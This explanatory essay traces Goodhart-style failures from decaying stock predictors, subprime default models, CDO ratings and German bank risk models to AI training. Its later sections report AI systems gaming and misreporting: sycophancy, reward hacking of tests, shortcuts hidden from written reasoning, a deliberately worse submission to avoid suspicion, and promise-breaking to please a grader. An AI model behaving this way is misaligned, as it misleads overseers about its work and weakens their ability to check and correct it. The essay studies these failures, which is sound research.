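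McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, because some investors trade on a result before it appears in print. This makes the remaining 32 percentage points a lower limit on the effect of publication. Both limits assume that nothing else changed. To allow for general changes in the market, they also compared each portfolio with the average of all the portfolios in the same month. With this adjustment, the declines were 31% before publication and 53% after it, which reduces the publication effect to 22 points.

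Other evidence supports the explanation that investors copied published strategies, and luck in the original sample would not account for it. After a predictor was published, the returns of the portfolio based on it moved more closely with those of portfolios based on other published predictors, and less closely with those based on predictors still unpublished. Short selling also increased in the stocks expected to do badly according to the predictor. Returns after publication were lower for portfolios of stocks that were cheaper and less risky to trade.

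In the first 12 months after the original data ended, returns were about the same as before, and they fell only later. If luck had inflated the original returns, they should have dropped immediately. Luck may therefore account for less than the full 26% decline, although McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

Other researchers give overfitting more weight. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar report that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in the decline of predictors' Sharpe ratios. Predictors published later decline more, which could mean that investors copy more or that researchers search more. The other important variables relate directly to overfitting, including the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor. Quantpedia's *In-Sample vs. Out-Of-Sample Analysis of Trading Strategies*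 describes an international study that found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors may copy more there, but researchers also found most of the predictors in US data, where luck would therefore have inflated the returns.

### Do published predictors replicate?

Bailey and colleagues suspected that a large proportion of the backtests in academic journals were misleading. Two large replication projects had more favourable results. For *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022), Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt several hundred published predictors and released their code. Of the 161 predictors that were clearly significant in the original papers, 98% were significant again. In 2023, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen examined 153 factors across 93 countries, and according to Liu, most of the factors replicated outside the original samples.

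Chen and Zimmermann largely repeated the original calculations on data from the original years, which can expose errors and invented results but not predictors that were merely lucky in those years. Data from other countries are a better check for luck because the original researchers hadn't searched them, though markets often move together, so the check isn't fully independent.

Neither result contradicts McLean and Pontiff, who also rejected the hypothesis that returns vanish after publication. A predictor can lose more than half of its original return and still replicate, in the sense that its return remains positive. An investor who took the original figure as a forecast would then earn less than half of what they expected, but would still gain something by using the predictor.

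### AI agents that search over backtests

A language-model agent can repeatedly propose, backtest and revise a rule, so the number of trials can become very large. Gencay's study used an older model as the agent, but a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5, did no better. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design period and −0.33 afterwards.

In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) describes a system that lets an agent propose trading rules but keeps the final stretch of data locked until a single, irreversible test. In its thirteenth run, the agent found a rule for selling options on a fund of large US technology companies on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 over about 18 months of discovery data and 3.34 over six months of validation data. In the final test, from February to August 2026, the ratio fell to 0.26.

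Half a year is too short to measure the true ratio well, but the result was about two standard errors below a ratio near 3. Selection is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang found that similar positions earn their returns by absorbing sudden market shocks, so they look best in periods with few shocks.

Zhang reports every campaign, about two dozen, and most found nothing. One campaign tested 232 simple rules on funds. Four rules passed the first stage, including both buying after a 20-day rise and buying after a 20-day fall. The market had been rising, so almost any rule for buying looked good. Two findings survived their tests, one of which was that stocks with a high share of trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse later.

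Simulated data can separate an agent's errors of judgement from changes in the market. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), Liu gave four agents 700 months of artificial returns and eight possible predictors. When none of the predictors worked, the agents reported a winning forecast in 16% to 44% of samples, while a standard test corrected for multiple comparisons gave a false positive in 8%. Telling three of the agents to apply a 5% significance level and count everything they had tried reduced their false positives to between 0% and 3%, but these agents also missed more real signals. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate for a weak but real predictor fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%.

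Published successes often rest on narrow tests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a re-evaluation of language-model strategies that earlier studies had tested on three to eight stocks over a few months. When the strategies were tested on more than 100 stocks over 20 years, their advantages largely disappeared. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) reports that its agent's predictors held up after correction for multiple testing and on later data. It credits this to requiring the agent to give an economic reason for each predictor. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.43 for an agent that ranked stocks using live web searches, but that agent wasn't choosing among backtests, so the result doesn't show whether choosing that way is safe.

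The most encouraging large test, *AutoAlphaBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), allowed nine AI models about five backtests for each predictor, then evaluated the submitted predictors on Chinese stocks from January 2023 to September 2026. Portfolios built from Claude Opus 5.5's predictors beat an index of smaller Chinese companies by 7 to 20 percentage points a year, depending on how much guidance the model had. With so few backtests per predictor, the models had little room to select predictors that did well by chance. But they may have learned about part of the test period from their training data.

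## Field studies: credit and bank risk models once people respond to them

Lenders and banks use models to predict losses, and people whose income depends on those predictions may change what they do, which can make an accurate model inaccurate. Such failures are the causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law. A backtested trading rule, by contrast, can disappoint even if nobody reacts to it, because its record was partly luck. Much of the field evidence on how people respond to models comes from American mortgages, the securities that banks built from them, and German bank loans.

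### Mortgage default models

A mortgage lender can use two kinds of information. *Hard information* is easy to document, such as the applicant's credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. *Soft information* is difficult for an outsider to verify, such as a loan officer's suspicion that the applicant may soon lose their job. A lender that keeps the loan has a reason to collect both. Investors who buy the loan can base the price only on hard information, so a lender that plans to sell the loan gains little from collecting soft information.

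Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other twenty, whom an interview would identify, have a 30% chance. If the lender interviews everyone and rejects the twenty, 5% of its loans default, and a model fitted to those loans will predict a 5% risk for this score. If the lender then stops interviewing and accepts all 100, the default rate rises to 10% while the model still predicts 5%, even though nobody has falsified a credit score.

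Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in US subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans to investors as securities in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. The data came from a vendor that covered more than 90% of the subprime loans sold this way.

Interest rates changed as the theory predicts. A borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where soft information should matter most. Lenders had apparently stopped using much of the information they once collected. If they had only been accepting riskier borrowers because funding was cheaper, the range of rates would have widened.

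Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans made in 1997–2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, which was 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and for loans that were large relative to the value of the house. For loans made from 2003 onwards, the errors were also larger when borrowers had not fully documented their income and assets. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used the same method to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most subprime loans, and the average error was close to zero.

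In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues emphasise that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported variables even if they looked bad on unreported ones. A lender that did this would be selecting borrowers whose risk the model underestimated, which is worse than neglecting to interview them.

### The effect of house prices

US house prices fell sharply after the boom, which would have increased defaults whatever lenders did. But the national index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so a national fall in prices can't explain the errors for loans made in 2004 or before. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues tried two corrections. They first refitted the model using all loans made before the year in question, then also included the actual change in house prices in each state over the following two years,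 which no forecaster could have known.

| Model | Shortfall for 2005 loans | Shortfall for 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Fitted to all earlier years | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Also given later house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

House prices therefore account for about 40% of the refitted model's error for 2005 and 60% for 2006. The rest isn't necessarily due to lost soft information, because the model was fitted mostly to years of rising prices. Data from those years contain little evidence about how borrowers behave when prices collapse, so the model's predictions might be inaccurate even with the actual fall in prices as an input.

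*Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) raises a more general objection. Using millions of loans of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016, Kiefer and Mayock fitted models to each year's loans and tested them on the other years. Both the standard statistical model and a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees could be very inaccurate, even after 2008, when the private market for mortgage securities had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to economic changes that alter how a borrower's characteristics relate to later default. About 12% of the loans made in 2007 defaulted within two years, compared with 1.4% of the home-purchase loans made in 2015.

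A default model can therefore fail badly without any change in lenders' incentives, so the size of the errors alone is weak evidence that selling loans caused them. Better evidence is that interest rates came to depend so heavily on the reported variables, which general economic instability doesn't explain. Better credit scores might explain it, but they should also have made the default predictions more accurate.

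All the loans in the data were eventually sold, and Rajan and colleagues did not know what share of its loans each lender sold. Their argument depends on lenders being unsure which loans they would have to keep, and on a market-wide rise in loan sales. Anything else that changed steadily between 1997 and 2006 could have contributed to their results.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Investment banks bought mortgages and other debts, pooled them, and divided the pool into *tranches* that take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche takes the first losses. The senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are worthless, so it can be much safer than the debts in the pool. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows that this structure also magnifies errors.

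In their simplest example, the pool contains two bonds, each of which pays \$1 or defaults and pays nothing. The senior tranche pays \$1 unless both bonds default. If each bond has a probability of default $p$ and the correlation between defaults is $\rho$, the senior tranche fails with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=10\%$ and no correlation, this is 1%. A bank can pool the senior tranches of two such pairs and divide them again. If the pairs are independent, the new senior tranche has only a 0.01% chance of failing. The table shows what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

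| True situation | Each bond fails | Senior tranche fails | Repackaged senior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Default probability is 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.16% |
| Correlation within pairs is 0.2 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Both | 20% | 7.2% | 0.52% |

Doubling the risk of each bond multiplies the risk of the senior tranche by 4 and that of the repackaged tranche by 16. An error in the correlation nearly triples the risk of the senior tranche without changing the risk of any single bond.

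Even an analyst whose estimate is right on average can underestimate these risks. Suppose the default probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average is still 10%, but the senior tranche now has a 1.25% chance of failing instead of 1%. If the same uncertainty applies to both pairs, the repackaged tranche's chance of failing rises from 0.01% to about 0.026%. Coval and colleagues recommend that rating agencies account for this uncertainty, and say that far fewer securities would then qualify for the top rating, AAA.

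They also simulated a more realistic case with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. They combined the pools' middle tranches and divided them again into junior, middle and senior tranches. The new middle tranche qualified for a AAA rating. If the true default probability had been 7.5%, it would have deserved only a rating in the BBB range, the lowest investment grade. If the probability had been 10%, it would have lost half its expected payoff. The senior tranches of the original pools would have lost only 0.01% of theirs, so the repackaging caused most of the loss.

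The mortgage errors were large enough to matter on this scale. For loans made in 2004, Rajan and colleagues' model predicted a default rate of about 6%, less than half the true figure. Repackaging had also become common. According to Coval and colleagues, the share of *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs, the general name for these tranched pools) backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. By August 2008, an index of BBB-rated subprime securities issued in early 2007 had fallen to about 5 cents on the dollar, so CDOs built from securities like these were almost certain to fail.

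### Designing securities to meet a rating

The banks that designed CDOs could search for structures that the rating models rated too highly, although honest mistakes alone would be enough to produce these losses. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, report that designers had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. An issue typically went ahead only if its tranches received specified minimum ratings, and the bank could change the structure until they did. A bank that wants the largest possible AAA tranche will tend to choose structures whose risk the software underestimates. The banks' access to the software does not show how much of the rating error came from this selection.

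Buyers could also exploit the fact that a rating reflects how likely a security is to default or how much it is likely to lose, but not when the losses will occur. Coval and colleagues point out that investors should demand a higher yield from a security that fails only in a severe recession, when their other investments are also doing badly. A buyer who looks for the highest yield at a given rating will therefore tend to pick such securities, including senior CDO tranches. More accurate default probabilities would not solve this problem, because the rating would still not reflect when losses occur.

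Regulation added to the demand by requiring banks to hold only half as much capital against AAA-rated securities as against other investment-grade ones. Some buyers may also have understood the risk. RealClearMarkets' *Blame The Models* (2008), an opinion column, suggests that a pension fund manager who bought complex credit investments was probably getting around restrictions on high-risk assets. If so, the rating helped the manager because it understated the risk.

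Griffin and Tang compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under a rating agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. Their data came from one of the three major agencies and covered 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases, and its adjustments added 12.1 percentage points on average. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst under the model, the model's average AAA share was 42.6%, while the agency's was 69.4%. For the fifth that did best, the AAA share was 85.3%, with practically no adjustment.

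Differences in manager experience, insurance and other protections between CDOs did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more later, so the agency would have done better to follow its model. The agency added these 12.1 points after running the model, so designers exploiting the model's flaws can't have produced them. Competition for business is a more likely cause. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that agencies made upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

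Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own published default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about \$86 billion less. These figures measure how far the agency departed from its own rules. They don't show how much of the later losses came from those departures, because the calculation accepts the model's assumptions about the underlying debts. If those assumptions were too optimistic, the true risk was higher than the figures imply.

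### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank *capital* is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced from 2007, banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required. A lower estimated probability of default meant less capital, which allowed the bank to lend more with the same shareholders' money. Banks therefore benefited when their own models produced low estimates.

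*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) compared the default rates that German banks estimated for this purpose with the actual default rates. The estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank predicted that 1% of a group of loans would default, an error of this size would mean that 1.5% to 2% did.

German banks introduced the new approach in stages, so Behn and colleagues could compare loans made under the new rules with loans made under the old ones. The financial crisis, which began soon after the reform and could have made any forecast look too optimistic, should have affected both groups. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates, yet the banks held less capital against them. The study of American mortgages had no such comparison group, because the whole market changed over the same years. The German comparison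 supports a causal reading if the loans moved to the new rules first would otherwise have performed like the rest.

Behn and colleagues also found that the banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the new approach. This suggests that the banks recognised a risk missing from the estimates they gave the regulator, which is hard to reconcile with honest error. They may have responded to the rule by deliberately keeping those estimates low, or by estimating risk honestly and then favouring borrowers who were riskier than estimated, because such loans paid high interest and required little capital.

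The reform was meant to match capital more closely to risk, but it also shifted lending towards the large banks that used the models. Their capital requirements fell, and Behn and colleagues report that they gained business from smaller banks that had not adopted the approach.

The economist Jón Daníelsson had predicted this kind of trouble before the reform. His corollary to Goodhart's law, stated in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2001), is that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it for regulation. He argues that market data depend on how people in the market behave, so statistics from calm periods give little guidance in a crisis. If many banks must reduce their holdings whenever their measured risk rises, a fall in prices makes them all sell, and prices fall further. A model fitted to data from before that requirement would not reflect such selling.

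"Breaks down" is stronger than the German results support. The banks' estimates were systematically too low, but they could still have distinguished safe loans from risky ones. The German evidence also concerns how banks chose or measured their own loans, which is a different type of failure from forced selling. Forced selling can make a model wrong even if every bank reports honestly.

### Predicting when people can manipulate the inputs

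If a statistician knows how people will respond to a prediction formula, the formula can allow for it. Hennessy and Goodhart study the case in which the original data are honest but people later alter their inputs at a known cost. Consider a formula that multiplies each input $j$ by a weight $b_j$ and adds up the results. Suppose a person gains one unit for every unit by which their score rises, and moving an input by $m$ costs $\tfrac{c}{2}m^2$. They will keep moving the input until the next small step costs as much as it gains, which happens at $m=b_j/c$. Their score is then too high by

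$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_j b_j^2$$

A formula with a single weight of 2 has a bias of $4/c$, while one with two weights of 1 has a bias of $2/c$. Spreading the weight over several inputs reduces the reward for manipulating any one of them.

Statisticians use *ridge regression*, which penalises the sum of squared weights, usually to stop a formula from fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the same penalty is a natural response to manipulation with this kind of cost. Another common method, the *lasso*, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. It corresponds to costs that rise so steeply that people can move each input by at most about the same fixed amount.

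Neither penalty is right if the cost of manipulation depends on the percentage change in an input. Suppose overstating an income by 10% costs the same whether the true income is \$50,000 or \$100,000. If the cost is quadratic in that percentage, the person earning \$100,000 will overstate their income by four times as many dollars as the person earning \$50,000. Manipulation then distorts the differences between people's scores as well as the average, so subtracting a constant from every score can't correct it.

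For costs of either kind, Hennessy and Goodhart propose that the statistician calculate how people would alter their inputs under each candidate formula, change the training data accordingly, and measure the prediction errors. The best formula has the smallest errors on the changed data, though it may fit the original data less well than an ordinary regression does.

This requires a good estimate of what manipulation costs, and it accounts only for altered inputs. Rajan and colleagues tested whether borrowers had manipulated their credit scores by looking for scores that fell soon after the loan, as manipulated scores should have. These falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the default model had failed most badly for borrowers with low scores. Correcting for manipulated scores would therefore probably not have improved the mortgage models much. The statistician would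 instead have had to predict that lenders would stop collecting information that was never in the data.

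## Deployed AI systems and large training runs

Companies that sell AI systems train them on several rewards at once, change many things between versions, and have no gold reward model to score the result. Evidence of overoptimisation outside small experiments therefore comes mostly from incidents that developers have chosen to describe and tests designed to catch models cheating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

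On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release was complete by Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

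OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

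A made-up example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 points below. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on the thumbs signal, the frank answer leads by 0.20 points. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. If the KL penalty coefficient is 0.05, ideal optimisation multiplies the odds of the frank answer against the flattering one by about 55 in the first case and divides them by about 7 in the second.

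The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

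The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was also the new training signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, that error raises the score in both training and the test. Similarly, a gold reward model can't reveal failures caused by mistakes it shares with the proxy.

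A trading rule that did well in a backtest by luck usually disappoints on new data because the luck doesn't repeat, so out-of-sample testing can expose it. The A/B test also used new data, from people whose reactions had not trained the model, but those people liked flattery too, so the model still did well. Out-of-sample testing can't expose a proxy that consistently measures the wrong thing.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That fits the theory of omitted goals, with long-term satisfaction as the goal left out. But neither account includes a measurement of long-term satisfaction before or after the update. OpenAI itself judged, after the release, that the update had made ChatGPT worse. The testers' remarks also look wiser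 in hindsight, because similar remarks about an update that turned out well would probably have gone unreported.

The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs signal but with all the other changes. OpenAI also changed the proxy itself, whereas the experiments with gold reward models keep the proxy fixed and increase only the optimisation pressure. The incident is good evidence that a plausible-looking proxy can mislead an experienced developer, but it can't show whether less training on the same mixture of rewards would have produced a better model.

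### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

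Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

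Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty applied only when the model wrote about them. Suppose a shortcut adds $g$ to the reward and mentioning it subtracts $p$. Taking the shortcut openly yields $g-p$, avoiding it yields 0, and taking it silently yields $g$. Taking it silently yields the most whatever the size of the penalty, so a larger penalty would not have fixed the problem and would only have increased the advantage of silence over disclosure.

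If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features Google measured, shortcuts the model did not mention became about four times as common ($1.26\times36.4/11.2\approx4.1$), and those it did mention fell by only about 10%. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% increase. Reward hacking might have become more common anyway as the model learned which shortcuts worked. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

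The size of the effect may vary between models. Cheng observes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to. A model with that ability could presumably learn more easily to leave things out of its reasoning.

### Tests as rewards

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as running a program against a set of tests. This removes some kinds of error, since flattery and a confident tone can't make a test pass. But the tests are still a proxy, because they cover only some of the cases in which the user wants the software to work.

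*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between AI agents' results on visible and hidden tests in 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. In each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features. For a database, for example, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, while a hidden test joins two tables, groups the results and filters the groups. The specification already required such combinations to work.

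Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored between 43 and 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

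Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Suppose an honest programmer builds features that each work correctly in 90% of the situations their own tests don't cover. If the failures are independent, a hidden test that combines five features will pass only 59% of the time. The program can have a gap of about 40 points even though nobody tried to game the tests. This would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps. Other cases are more clearly reward hacking, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs and their expected outputs.

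More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. In several settings, the largest gaps grew as the agents kept revising their programs. This resembles overoptimisation but doesn't prove it, since the hidden score may still be rising, only more slowly than the visible one. Stronger selection on the visible tests also did not always do more harm. One search method, which always kept the program with the best visible score so far, produced the largest gap for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. For OpenCode, an open-source agent, the same method did better on the hidden tests than a method that explored several branches.

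Impossible tasks separate cheating from lack of skill more cleanly, because a model can succeed at them only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, gives the following rates for two of the company's models:

| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
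| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every row and responded much more to the instruction not to cheat. A model that cheats less when told not to can evidently identify its shortcut as unwelcome at least some of the time. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists and a capable model may find it.

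*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found some hacking in all three commercial agents it tested, even on clearly specified problems, but far more on ambiguous ones. None of them altered the test files on the 145 clear problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less often.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests.

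### Drift into errors and aiming at the grader

A policy can exploit errors in a reward without representing the reward. If flattering answers score well, training makes flattery more common, even if the model has not learned that flattery scores well. A model may instead have learned that something scores its work, and may choose the actions it expects to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and calls the scorer the *grader*, whether it is a reward model, a set of tests or a monitor.

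The two explanations can predict the same behaviour until the grader changes. A policy that has merely drifted into flattery will keep flattering until further training changes it, whereas a reward-seeking model should behave differently as soon as it learns that the grader now rewards something else. Researchers can therefore look for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader.

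Stating the new belief in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models often recognise the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead continued training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the belief were true. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

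They made two versions of each model with opposite beliefs. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One version of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs in which the two versions used comprehensions, the measure is

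$$\text{grader gap}=R_1-R_2$$

A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference. Giving users the opposite preference is essential, because otherwise a model that optimises for pleasing users might infer that they share the grader's taste. This happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

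To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other kinds of task, it was less accurate for the user-pleasing model, with the gap slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training of that model, which had started out leaning towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the result also means that a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence that a model aims to please the grader.

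They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the grader gap grew during the run, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main kinds of task, but the results were mixed on the other two.

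A second experiment gave the model a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One version of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
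|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken promises at about the same rate before it received the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The documents changed its behaviour most when they described a grader that rewards honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model was honest, but its honesty depended on a belief about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

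The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), examines two other explanations for the increase and finds that neither accounts for it. Later checkpoints might have learned more from the documents, or remembered them more often because they reasoned at greater length. The small changes in the comparisons without a grader also count against both explanations. But all the checkpoints come from one training run, and they lacked the safety training that the released o3 received, so the percentages don't describe the product people used.

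Other evidence suggests that some models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than the model's words because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. Two of the o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42% of cases but wrote about it in only 30–32%, so a developer who relied on written reasoning would have missed some cases.

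Drift alone can explain the GPT-4o episode, since nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model represented who was pressing the feedback buttons. The Google incident fits either explanation. Training could have removed the words without the model representing the penalty, or the model could have learned to hide its shortcuts. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* can't distinguish the two explanations either, because they measure only the finished program. Even the lookup table might come from a learned habit of making visible tests pass.

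Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour of this kind as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles an aim of scoring well. Training a model to hack rewards seems to encourage the more general tendency. Redwood Research trained two open models to do this, and the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

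The closest parallel in finance to a model that optimises for its grader is the bank that used the rating agency's software to redesign its securities. The GPT-4o case is more like an investor buying shares in a lucky company, because in both cases the error existed before anyone looked for it.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Training in more kinds of situation may encourage reward-seeking, although it is an obvious response when a proxy fails outside the situations it was designed for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

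A much simpler model than theirs shows the idea. Suppose training runs for 1,000 steps, and a strategy's weight increases by 1% on each step where it earns extra reward. A trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as a general strategy of working out what the grader checks, which helps in every environment. With one environment, both grow equally and the trick keeps its lead. With ten environments used equally often, the trick earns extra reward on only 100 steps and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy grows about 21,000-fold and ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which reward-seeking wins even from a very low starting point if there is enough variety.

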